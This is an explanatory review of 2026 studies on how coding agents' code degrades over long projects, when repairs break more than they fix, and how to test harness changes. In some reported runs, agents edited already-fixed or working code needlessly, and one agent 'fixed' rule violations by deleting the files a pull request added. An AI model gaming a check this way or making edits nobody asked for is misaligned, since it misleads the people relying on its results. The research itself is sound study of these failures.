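*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real project histories. It uses 100 stretches of history from 68 Python projects, with each stretch averaging 233 days and 71 commits. An agent system starts with the code from the beginning of a stretch and has up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests that the project's code passed at the end. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent edits the code.

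Their score first converts the number of passing tests, n, into a normalised change, a. Here n₀ is the number that passed at the start and n* the number that pass on the developers' final code:

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀ otherwise

The EvoScore is a weighted average of a over N rounds, where γ is a chosen constant:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

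With γ above 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose 100 tests pass at the start and 150 should pass at the end. An agent that reaches 120, then 140, then falls to 90 has changes of 0.4, 0.8 and −0.1. Its EvoScore is 0.37 with γ = 1 and 0.23 with γ = 2. If the order had been 90, 120, 140, the score with γ = 2 would be 0.56.

Chen and colleagues present the score as a measure of maintainability, reasoning that badly structured code will fail later changes. But a stronger model also passes more late tests, whatever the state of its code, and no run starts partway through from human-written code to separate the effect of model strength from that of code quality. The score also uses only the total number of passing tests, so a round that fixes ten tests and breaks ten others leaves it unchanged.

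The share of tasks that an agent finishes without causing a regression is therefore more informative for safety. Of 20 models, most did this in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did it in more than half. The share can be low even if the code doesn't get worse. If each of 20 rounds carried a constant 6.7% risk of breaking something, only 25% of tasks would finish without a regression, and at a constant 3.4% risk, half would.

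Better evidence for decay would be a regression risk that rises from round to round. Regressions became more frequent over time for 12 of the 20 models, and the average regression got smaller for 11. Neither trend is convincing, since 20 coin tosses give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time. The evaluation's rules also made regressions more likely than in ordinary work, because neither agent could run the tests, so a broken feature came to light only in the next round.

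### How much isolated tests overstate success

Most benchmarks give an agent one task on code that people wrote and then reset the code. Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, measured how much this inflates agents' results. Their dataset, SWE-STEPS, has 168 chains of three to 11 real pull requests from six Python projects. They tested agents on 15 of the chains, which contain 80 pull requests. The agents either started each pull request from the developers' code or worked through the whole chain in one long conversation, building on their own earlier changes.

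| Model | Completed separately (of 80) | Completed in sequence (of 80) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 | 35 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 25 | 20.0 |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 35 | 26 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 35 | 10.0 |
| GPT 5.2 Chat | 45 | 39 | 7.5 |

The average drop is about 14 points. Shastry and colleagues emphasise the "spillover" from earlier buggy or inefficient code, but conversation length also differs between the two settings, and their failure analysis suggests that this matters. Sonnet 4.5 failed 27 pull requests separately and 45 in sequence. A language model classified 20 of the 45 failures as cases where the agent worked on an earlier request instead of the current one. In one case, the agent had to fix a function that flattens nested data, but it saw old test results for a different feature, took that feature to be the task, and wrote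 it again.

Confusion of this kind could account for all 18 extra failures. A team can avoid much of it by starting a new conversation for each request. BOBA did this and found an average loss of only one point on agents' own verified code. The drop in SWE-STEPS is therefore a good reason to be cautious about isolated benchmark scores, but it is weak evidence that the code itself had become harder to change.

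### Two projects outside the benchmarks

In 2026, agents working in parallel at Anthropic built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. As the work went on, new changes began to break features that had worked before. This happened even though a compiler is a favourable project for agents, since the C language has a detailed standard and there are many existing programs to test a compiler on. Such regressions would probably be harder to notice in a business program with vaguer requirements and fewer tests.

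The second case is a practitioner's report, not a study. HumanLayer, a company that sells tools for coding agents, let agents develop a system for three or four months with light supervision. The team left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* (2026), the agents produced 30,000 to 40,000 lines, including an "insanely complicated state machine" spread over four processes that communicated in three different ways. HumanLayer archived all of the code.

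Dex Horthy, the founder who told the story, has a commercial interest in the lesson that agents need close human direction. He gave no count of defects or regressions, and nobody ran the same project with more supervision. The company may have abandoned a program that was past break-even, or one that its developers no longer understood. But his explanation, that agents imitate the poor code they find, matches what Sun and colleagues measured for security flaws.

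### Steady decline, levelling off or collapse

The newest evidence on the shape of the decline comes from *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), published in November. It has 69 projects of five to 15 steps each, 574 steps in total, and most steps have a two-hour limit. In one project, an agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it for four later versions of the language. Every step starts from the agent's own code, and most steps also test behaviour from earlier ones.

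Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each project. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed every step in only 18.5% of its runs. That is still far more than the roughly 1% of eight-step runs that would succeed if each step had an independent 56.8% chance of passing. Successes and failures cluster: across all models, a step passed 70.2% of the time after a success and 14.1% after a failure.

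Those two rates are enough to produce a curve that falls and then levels off. If a share p of runs pass one step, the share that pass the next is

0.702p + 0.141(1 − p)

Across all models, 40.7% of steps passed in the first fifth of a project. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 36.9%, 34.8% and 33.6%, eventually settling at 32.1%. The actual rate in the last fifth was 27.8%, so constant rates reproduce about two-thirds of the fall. The rest could come from decaying code or from harder requests late in the projects. This is only a rough check, because the 14.1% reflects both the damage a failure does and the tendency of hard projects to produce many failures in a row. Running the later steps from correct code would have separated the two, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this.

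For all nine models, the share of runs that had passed every step so far fell most sharply between the first and second fifths of a project. A collapse after long accumulation should instead show up as a late drop.

In some individual projects, agents do reach a point where they suddenly fail many more tests. In the first version of SlopCodeBench, all seven agent configurations passed every test at the first two checkpoints of the code-search problem. At the third, which introduced searches by structure, most still passed more than 80% of the tests, but two dropped to 52.3%. The program was still small and new, so age and size had little to do with the drop. It came when a new requirement didn't fit the design those two had chosen.

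A similar drop occurs near the end of a project in Multi-step SWE, in which agents built the program that runs code on the Ethereum blockchain and updated it through 14 versions. Of 36 runs, 13 to 16 passed each of the first seven steps and 10 to 12 passed each of the next four. Only six, three and six runs passed the last three steps, which introduced new cryptographic functions. The rise from three to six at the final step suggests that the requests had become harder, since the number of passing runs should not recover if the code had become impossible to change.

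Shastry and colleagues also recorded a sudden rise in a tool's estimate of the technical debt in Gemini 3 Pro's code, which came in the last fifth of its work on the Haystack project. The agent still completed all seven pull requests, and the rise had no visible effect on whether the code worked. One model's run on one project can't establish a threshold.

None of these studies shows a point, common to many projects, beyond which changes suddenly start to fail. The structural scores rise gradually, pass rates fall early and then flatten, and sudden drops appear where a particular request is hard. There could still be a threshold further on, since the longest of these runs has 20 rounds, while people kept changing the telephone exchange for more than 15 years. The studies also don't count new defects per fix, so b could have passed 1 on some projects without showing up in these measures.

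### Whether newer models decline more slowly

In SWE-CI, each company's newer models always had higher EvoScores than its older ones, and the gains were largest among models released in 2026. These scores show that newer models get further, but not that their code decays more slowly. SlopCodeBench measures the code itself, and its results differ between the two largest American developers. The table shows results from the benchmark's latest version with the plain prompt, listing each developer's models in order of release.

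| Model | Checkpoints fully passed | Mean erosion | Mean verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's models wrote steadily less eroded code, while Anthropic's got slightly worse. Even GPT 5.5's erosion is well above the human projects' median of about 0.3. These figures are averages over all checkpoints, so a lower one could mean either that the code started cleaner or that it eroded more slowly. The prompt experiment shows that code can start cleaner without eroding more slowly.

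The evidence on later models is thinner. Horthy ran Claude Fable and GPT Sol on six of the problems, which have 30 checkpoints in total. Each model fully passed 10 checkpoints (33.3%), more than twice GPT 5.5's rate on the full set, though these six problems may be easier. He reports that defects still accumulated with every model as the problems went on, and he doesn't treat the test as conclusive.

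Multi-step SWE includes only recent models, so it can't show progress between generations. It does show that stronger models keep passing every step for longer. The share of Claude Opus 5.5's runs that had passed every step so far fell from 54.7% in the first fifth of a project to 19.2% in the last fifth, about a third of where it started. Grok 4.7's share fell from 13.1% to 1.4%, about a tenth of where it started. Some of that difference must come from Opus 5.5 being better at each step, whatever code it inherits. To find out whether its code also decays more slowly, researchers would have to run each step from a correct solution as well as from the agent's own code, and compare how the gap between the two sets of results grows for older and newer models. Zeng and colleagues list the runs from correct code as future work.

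## When an agent's repairs do more harm than good

None of the long runs included a count of how much each repair fixed and how much it broke. Researchers have made that count in a narrower setting, where a model receives a program and must find and repair its bugs without knowing whether it has any. This is the only setting where measurements clearly show that agents break more than they fix.

### Looking for bugs in working code

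*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) tested repeated repair by a model on 40 C++ submissions to each of 20 programming-competition problems. Some submissions were correct and some were faulty, and a typical one had about 40 lines. In each round the model saw only the program, with no description of the problem, no tests and no record of earlier rounds. It could declare the program free of bugs or change it, and the resulting program was used in the next round. A program counted as working only if it passed all the hidden tests.

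The damage rate, d, is the chance that a round breaks a working program, and the repair rate, p, is the chance that it fixes a faulty one. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024 that could make one edit per round, d was 0.424 and p was 0.041.

If a share c of the programs works before the round, the share that works afterwards is

c(1 − d) + (1 − c)p

The round helps only if it repairs more programs than it breaks, so (1 − c)p must exceed cd. Rearranged, this gives

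c < p / (p + d)

With Qwen's rates, a round of repair reduces the number of working programs if more than about 9% of the programs (0.041/0.465) already work.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 programs work. The first round breaks 339 and repairs 8, which leaves 469 working. The second breaks 199 and repairs 22, which leaves 292. After that the formula is probably too pessimistic. Wang-Lin and colleagues had switched off the model's randomness, so once it judges a program bug-free, it gives the same verdict in every later round, and such programs make up a growing share of those that still work.

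In the first round, the model breaks about 41 programs for each one it repairs. That ratio corresponds to b, the number of new defects per fix, although a program with three new defects counts only once. If 9% of the programs had worked at the start, the same model would have a ratio of 1, with the same rates of breaking working programs and repairing broken ones. So b depends on how much of the code worked to begin with, as well as on the agent's skill.

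Even the repair rate of 0.041 overstates the model's ability to repair code, because it comes from runs that started with working programs, where every repair undid damage that the model had done itself. In runs that started with people's faulty submissions, the repair rate was 0.004, or one in 250. The table takes damage rates from runs that started with working code and repair rates from runs that started with faulty code, again without randomness.

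| Model and type of edit | Damage rate | Repair rate | Break-even share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one edit | 0.424 | 0.004 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole program rewritten | 0.099 | 0.019 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one edit | 0.293 | 0.023 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole program rewritten | 0.165 | 0.101 | 38% |

Rewriting the whole program was safer than making single edits, perhaps because changing one line often requires a matching change elsewhere. Single edits also produced more cycles. In one cycle, Gemini changed a length from "l - k + 1" to "l - k" and changed it back in the next round, each time reporting that the program calculated the length incorrectly.

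Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen's internal activations that separates programs it confidently classifies as buggy from those it classifies as sound. When they pushed the activations towards "sound", the model stopped editing, which left every working program intact but repaired no faulty ones. This kind of caution isn't enough, because halving both d and p slows the decline but leaves the break-even point, p/(p + d), unchanged. To move that point, the model needs information that distinguishes faulty code from working code.

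The experiment left out most of that information. Without a description of the problem, nobody could tell whether the office program should send its reminder on day 30 or day 31. The results are therefore a warning about asking a model to "find the bugs" without context, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary repair.

### Stronger models that know what the code should do

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the reviewing model the problem statement but still didn't let it run the code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard competition problems, then reviewed both sets and submitted a final version. The break-even shares in the last column follow from the counts.

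| Writer | Reviewer | Working drafts | Faulty drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Working after review | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 | 90% |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 | 91% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 | 71% |

These models are far better than the small ones, and review greatly improved GPT-5.5's drafts. But review made Claude's drafts worse, because 91% of them already worked and the reviewer does more harm than good once that share passes 71%. In one case GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding medians with another that failed the hidden tests.

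A team can't measure a reviewer's rates once and apply them everywhere. GPT-5.5 repaired 64% of its own faulty drafts but only 30% of Claude's, probably because the problems that defeated Claude were harder. The 30% is a rough figure because Claude had only ten faulty drafts. As the first draft improves, fewer faults remain, each is harder to repair, and there is more working code to break.

### What a failing test adds

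Arimbur's *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models on writing short Python functions for two standard benchmarks. A model revised its code only if the function failed its tests. It then received the error message and tried again, up to four times, stopping as soon as the tests passed. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on one benchmark and by 16.0 to 30.0 on the other.

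Testing changes the damage rate, d, because a function that passes never goes back for repair. That makes d zero, at least for the behaviour that the tests cover. The break-even share is then p/p, or 100%, and another round can't lower the score.

The test can also raise the repair rate. It shows that a fault exists by giving an example of it, which *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) compares to a counterexample that refutes a conjecture. More specific error messages help more. In Arimbur's study, models repaired about 77% of errors whose message named an undefined variable or function, but only about 45% of errors where the code ran and gave a wrong answer. The repair rate also falls once the easy faults are fixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 15 of its 22 failures in the first round and only one more in the next three rounds.

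Part of the gain comes from having more attempts. When Arimbur let four models write five independent solutions instead of repairing one, the results were close to those of repair. They were better for the smallest model, equal for one and slightly worse for the other two. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) points out another limit, that the same tests stop the loop and supply the score. Damage that those tests don't cover therefore doesn't affect the score.

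Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, derived the same break-even rule and tried to isolate the effect of the test report. They gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 27 working and 27 faulty Python functions, five times each per condition, and varied only the report. With current test results, the model broke the working function in 4 of 135 attempts. It did so in 10 attempts with no results, 17 with a neutral text as long as a test report, and 34 with an outdated report from an earlier, faulty version of the function. Only the difference between outdated and current reports was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

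Current results did not improve repair in this experiment. The model repaired 120 of 135 faulty functions with them and 126 without. This may be because Gao and colleagues kept only tasks for which an earlier run had produced a correct version, so the faults were within a model's ability to fix. The evidence that tests prevent damage is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they help a model find the fix.

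The outdated reports caused predictable harm. One function correctly shifts each letter of a text by four places, but an earlier, faulty version shifted them by twelve. When a smaller Qwen model received the corrected function with the old failure report, it changed the four back to twelve in all five runs. A harness that keeps old test output in a long conversation could cause the same mistake.

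Up-to-date test results don't help if the model keeps revising after the tests pass. When Gao and colleagues forced the smaller model to revise three times with current results, 82.0% of its functions were correct after the first revision and 67.3% after the second. They then added a gate that accepted an edit only if it passed a separate set of tests. The gate reduced the number of working functions the model broke from 13 of 135 to none, but it also reduced the number of faulty functions repaired from 100 to 93. The gate's benefit is uncertain because all 13 breakages came from three functions.

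Larger projects show a similar effect. Cuadron and Gupta raised completed chains from 51% to 59% with about the simplest outside signal possible, a message that verification had failed. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested a more detailed signal on pull requests to ten open-source projects. Wynter planted violations of project rules, such as a forbidden dependency between two layers, in 25 of the pull requests, and the other five were correct. Agents working alone usually edited the correct ones. When an external checker reported the location of each violation, they left the correct ones alone in all 75 runs. The share of faulty pull requests they repaired rose from 26% to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 93% for Claude Fable 5.1.

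Wynter's company sells the checker, which detected all 31 planted violations. No real checker would manage that on faults that nobody had chosen in advance. Still, the experiment measured both kinds of outcome. In 44 of 125 runs, Fable working alone removed the violation by deleting a file that the pull request had added. Counting only the remaining violations would make these runs look like successes, even though the feature was gone.

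### Counting fixes and regressions together

A change to the harness can increase both repairs and damage. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends Claude Code with written records of the agent's current hypothesis, findings, related files and unfinished work. When the agent changes a function's inputs, the harness also searches for callers, tests and documents that may need edits. Zou and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 on 37 sequences from *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of related bugs in real Python projects. The agent received all the bugs in a sequence at once and produced a single set of changes. The last column is based on 40, 45 and 37 fixes out of 114 bugs, the counts that match the percentages.

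| Harness | Bugs fixed | Regressions | Regressions per fixed bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 35.1% | 16 | 0.40 |
| StateHarness | 39.5% | 23 | 0.51 |
| LongHorizon-Harness | 32.5% | 47 | 1.27 |

StateHarness fixed five more bugs than plain Claude Code but caused seven more regressions. The fix rate alone would suggest an improvement. The benchmark counts a bug as fixed only if no test of earlier behaviour fails, so it records a repair that causes a regression as unfixed, just like a bug the agent left untouched. The fix rate doesn't distinguish these outcomes, though they are very different for users.

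Each regression in the last column is a failing test, and one bad edit can break many tests, so the column doesn't measure b. In a sequence from sqlglot, a program that translates between database languages, Claude Code made a broad change to shared code, ran the tests for the language in the bug report and stopped when they passed. The change broke ten other tests. StateHarness started with a similar change but also ran the tests for related languages, found one failing and narrowed the repair. Its regressions still rose overall, possibly because an agent that attempts more repairs has more chances to break something. The differences of five bugs and seven tests could also be due to chance.

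Zou and colleagues report a third measure, residual debt, which fell from 60 to 43. It counts regressions, outdated documents, callers that no longer match a function and similar leftovers, so the total improved even though one of its components got worse. A team comparing harnesses should look at fixes and regressions separately before combining them.

### From forty lines to a large repository

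The damage rate of 0.424 comes from a weak model working blind on tiny programs, and there is no reason to expect it from a current agent in a large codebase. The break-even rule still applies there, and it is stricter because most of the code works. Suppose an agent goes through 1,000 functions, of which 10 are faulty, and repairs 9 of them. If it breaks 1% of the other 990, it adds about 10 new faults, leaving about as many as before. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own draft solutions to hard competition problems, it broke 2.8% of the working ones. At that rate, the agent would break about 28 functions while repairing 9, although ordinary functions are probably easier to leave intact.

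A bug report makes a repair more likely to help because it directs the agent to code that is probably faulty, but reports go out of date. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from real projects for bugs that had already been fixed. Depending on the model, the agents still edited the program's code in 35% to 65% of cases. Many needless edits don't change what the program does, so the damage rate must be lower than these figures.

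Telling GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first, and to change nothing if the bug no longer occurred, raised the share of cases the model left alone from 60.5% to 88.5%. It didn't reduce the model's success on bugs that nobody had fixed yet. But on bugs that an earlier agent had fixed badly, the share of cases where the model wrongly left the code alone rose from 77% to 94%. Reproducing a bug lets the agent gather external evidence of whether the bug remains, but a weak reproduction test can pass on code that is still faulty.

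Unnecessary edits can also cause harm that appears only later. In one ChainSWE sequence, an agent rewrote three unrelated files while fixing a bug. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight tests for that bug failed.

Damage is harder to see in a large repository, where the tests rarely cover everything. Even in small programs, the measured damage depends on the tests. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model that revised its own solutions without running them broke working ones in 1.2% of cases according to the public tests and 5.0% according to the private ones. A team could estimate its own damage rate by asking an agent to look for bugs in a sample of its best-tested modules, then running the full test suite on everything the agent changed.

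## Testing a change to an agent's harness

A team can use its test suite to check code that an agent changed, but the suite is little help in checking a change to the agent itself. If a developer rewrites one line of the agent's instructions, every function in the harness still returns the same values, but the agent behaves slightly differently on every task. The team has to judge from many tasks whether the agent has become better or worse.

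### Coupling that passes through the model

Suppose the firm with the office program runs its own harness. The prompt includes the line "Don't run the tests more often than necessary", and the harness keeps all test output in the conversation. To save money, a developer makes the harness delete test output after five turns. An agent repairing the date function then loses the list of failing tests, doesn't rerun them because of the line in the prompt, and submits a broken repair. Each setting worked well without the other, and they interact only because the model reads both. They are in different files and neither uses the other, so no dependency graph would connect them.

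In 2015, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley and colleagues at Google, described the principle that changing anything changes everything. For example, a model that predicts which customers will pay late learns a weight for each input. If engineers add or remove one input, training shifts the weights on the others, so they can't improve one input in isolation. Changing a harness leaves the model's weights fixed, but the model processes the prompt, the tool descriptions and the conversation together, so a change to one can alter its response to the rest.

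*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured one such connection. An instruction file is a document in the repository, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the harness gives the model at the start of every session. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which this file prescribed one convention, such as printing progress messages, while all the existing code used another, such as logging them. They then had two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, add a feature to each project.

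The agents' choices between the two conventions matched the file in 649 of 720 cases (90.1%). Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to both harnesses giving the model the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's settings giving existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped. That sentence was stored outside the project, yet it changed how agents treated every module in it. It would probably do harm if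 a team had updated the file first and wanted agents to update old code to match, a case Xu and Wu didn't test.

### Three regressions in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Long pauses had made the program look frozen, and internal tests showed only slightly worse results at medium. Users preferred the better results at high effort, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

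On 26 March, developers tried to speed up sessions that had been idle for over an hour by clearing the model's old reasoning once. Because of a programming error, the harness cleared it again on every later turn. Claude went on working with no record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users reported forgetfulness and repetition. The defect got through human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments hid it, and finding the cause took more than a week.

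On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and normally to 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. Later, the company removed prompt lines one at a time and ran more evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April and blamed its combination with other prompt changes. Testing the line with an earlier prompt could have missed such an effect.

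The three changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish it from normal variation in complaints. The account comes from the company responsible and covers only the regressions it found, but it shows how much such regressions can differ. The first was a deliberate trade-off, the second was an ordinary defect that a developer could fix in the code, and the third was an instruction that worked correctly but had a bad effect. SZZ could trace the second to its origin, but a count of defects per fix would probably leave out the other two.

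Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, separately for each model, and gradually release any change that might reduce quality.

### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

The most thorough independent evidence comes from Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who studied how five open-source harnesses changed between March 2025 and February 2026. The slowest, OpenHands CLI, averaged 1.5 releases a week. Qwen Code, Gemini CLI and Codex averaged 10 to 12, and OpenCode averaged 18. Over the same period, Microsoft's VS Code editor averaged 0.8 and GitHub's command-line tool 0.6. The harnesses' releases had 7 to 14 commits each, compared with 421 for VS Code. Belady and Lehman's experience with oversized releases suggests that smaller ones are better, but they help only if somebody notices a bad release before the next one arrives.

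Ben Sghaier and colleagues then tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code. They ran the same open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server throughout, so only the harness changed. Each release attempted the same 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-Bench Verified twice, with a ten-minute limit per task. This produced 3,500 runs.

The releases resolved between 23% and 39% of tasks, with an average of 30.5%, and one of the earliest releases reached 39%. The resolve rate did not improve significantly over successive releases (correlation with release order = 0.208, p = 0.231).

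Token use did rise clearly, with a correlation of 0.743. (Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and customers usually pay by the token.) The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest about 668,000, an increase of 71%. The opening prompt grew by about 8%, and agents took 18% more turns. The harness resends the whole conversation at every turn, so total use grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, and 18% more turns means about 39% more tokens. The extra turns and the longer prompt together account for much of the increase.

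A single release could sharply increase token use. Version 0.1.5 appeared a day after 0.1.4 and also resolved 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Version 0.3.0 used 131% more tokens than its predecessor, but resolved 33% of tasks, up from 26%. In their discussion section, Ben Sghaier and colleagues put the two increases at 139% and 182%, without explaining the difference. The project's automated checks didn't stop either release, because none of its more than 300 tests runs the agent on representative coding tasks or sets a limit on tokens.

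Ben Sghaier and colleagues also divided the harness into ten components and looked for links between changes to each component and the results. They judged the riskiest to be the model interface, which formats requests to the model and interprets its replies, and context management, which selects which parts of the conversation the model sees. Resolve rates tended to fall when the balance of changes to the model interface shifted towards new code, and additions to context management were associated with higher token use.

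That ranking is plausible, since both components control what the model reads, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers looked for links between nine measures of change, ten components and three outcomes, both over the whole period and between consecutive releases. That allows up to 540 tests, in which chance alone would produce about 27 results with p below 0.05, and they report 11. They state that they corrected for multiple testing, but the p-values in their tables match uncorrected ones. The resolve rate for version 0.5.0, their main example of a model-interface regression, is 32.5% in one passage and 27% in another. A team could still reasonably check these two components first.

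### How many tasks a comparison needs

To interpret the flat resolve rate, we need to know how small a change the test could have detected. If a harness resolves a share p of all tasks of some kind, its score on n of them has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With a true pass rate of 60% and 50 tasks, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points, so a harness will score below 53% or above 67% about a third of the time. If two versions each run on their own set of 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 9.8 points.

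Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop from p₁ to p₂ and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of tasks it needs for each version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from choosing a 5% two-sided significance level and 80% power. For a drop from 60% to 55%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 tasks per version.

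Giving both versions the same tasks reduces this number because, as in the tests of agent-written starting code, only tasks with different results then matter. If d is the share of such tasks, then

n ≈ 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Drop to detect from 60% | Tasks per version, different tasks | Same tasks, 20% with different results | Same tasks, 12.3% with different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 160 | 100 |
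| 5 points | 1,530 | 630 | 390 |
| 3 points | 4,230 | 1,740 | 1,070 |

The 12.3% in the last column is the share of tasks on which two runs of the same release gave different results in the Qwen Code study. Results from two different releases will normally differ at least as often, so the column is close to the best case. If Anthropic's 3% drop meant three percentage points of pass rate, detecting it reliably would have taken more than a thousand tasks per version, even with pairing.

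Repeated runs can partly replace extra tasks. With 50 tasks, a team would need about eight runs of each task per version to detect a 5-point drop, if runs disagree as often as they did for Qwen Code and the change affects all tasks about equally. But the result would apply only to those 50 tasks. If none of them involve databases, more runs won't reveal that a change harms database work.

### What the Qwen Code result rules out

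The study ran each release 100 times, twice on each task. With 12.3% disagreement, the standard error of the difference between two releases is √(0.123/100), or about 3.5 points. The study could reliably detect a difference of about 10 points between two releases, but it had only about a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The researchers' interpretation of single steps, such as a gain from 27% to 34% after a five-line change to default settings, is therefore uncertain.

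The test was better at detecting a steady trend, because all 35 releases contribute to it. The scores spread over 16 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4. With that much scatter, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a steady improvement only if it totaled at least about 6 points over the whole period. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.51, so the data fit anything from a slight decline to a moderate improvement. The result rules out a large steady gain alongside the extra tokens, but it doesn't show that the harness's performance stayed the same.

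The same arithmetic supports the claim that harness changes matter. If all 35 releases were equally good, run-to-run noise would give each score a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 10 points apart. The observed gap of 16 points suggests that some releases were better than others, although the study can't reliably identify which.

The evidence also covers only one harness and one model, and a stronger model might cope better with a longer prompt. The ten-minute limit may have put later releases at a disadvantage, since an agent that takes more turns is more likely to run out of time.

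### Running the comparison

A usable test keeps the model and its settings fixed, including the reasoning effort. If another company hosts the model, the team should rerun the old harness alongside the new one instead of reusing earlier scores, in case the host has changed something. Both versions should start each task from fresh copies of the same code, with the same limits. Comparing the old version with itself first shows how many runs the real comparison needs.

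Before it sees any results, the team should decide how large a drop in success rate would block a release. It should also record tokens, tool calls and time, because changes in these are often easier to detect than changes in success. A token limit would have blocked version 0.1.5 of Qwen Code. But a low token count isn't good in itself, because an agent that gives up early also uses few tokens.

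Prompt changes need testing beyond removing lines one at a time. That method shows what each line does in the presence of the others, but two lines can be harmful only together. No team will test all 435 pairs in a 30-line prompt, but teams can at least test the complete prompt as users will receive it, with each model they can select.

At 18 releases a week, 390 runs per release comes to about 7,000 runs a week, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the Qwen Code project runs no such tests because of the cost. A cheaper plan is to run a small set of tasks on every release, to catch jumps in cost and collapses in performance, and a large comparison once a week. If the weekly comparison fails, the team can find the responsible release by binary search, which takes four or five more comparisons for 18 releases.

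Companies that use a harness but don't develop it can run the same test before they upgrade. Many coding harnesses update themselves unless the user opts out, so a company first has to pin the version it runs. It should also record that version next to the model's name, because otherwise it can't tell which of the two caused a change in results.

### Instruction files that nobody revises

Most teams don't write a harness, but many write an instruction file for one, and that file affects every task. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined AI configuration files in 441 repositories from 27 companies, including instruction files, coding standards and definitions of specialised agents. Developers had committed 73.8% of these files once and never changed them. The data cover about 14 months, so some of the files may not have needed a change yet.

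By contrast, *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale et al., 2026) describes an earlier study of 2,303 instruction files in 1,925 repositories, which found that developers actively maintain these files through small edits. The files had more than 10,000 commits, an average of over four each. The other sample, however, comes from private company repositories and includes many kinds of configuration. The average could also be over four even if a large share of the files were never edited after they were created.

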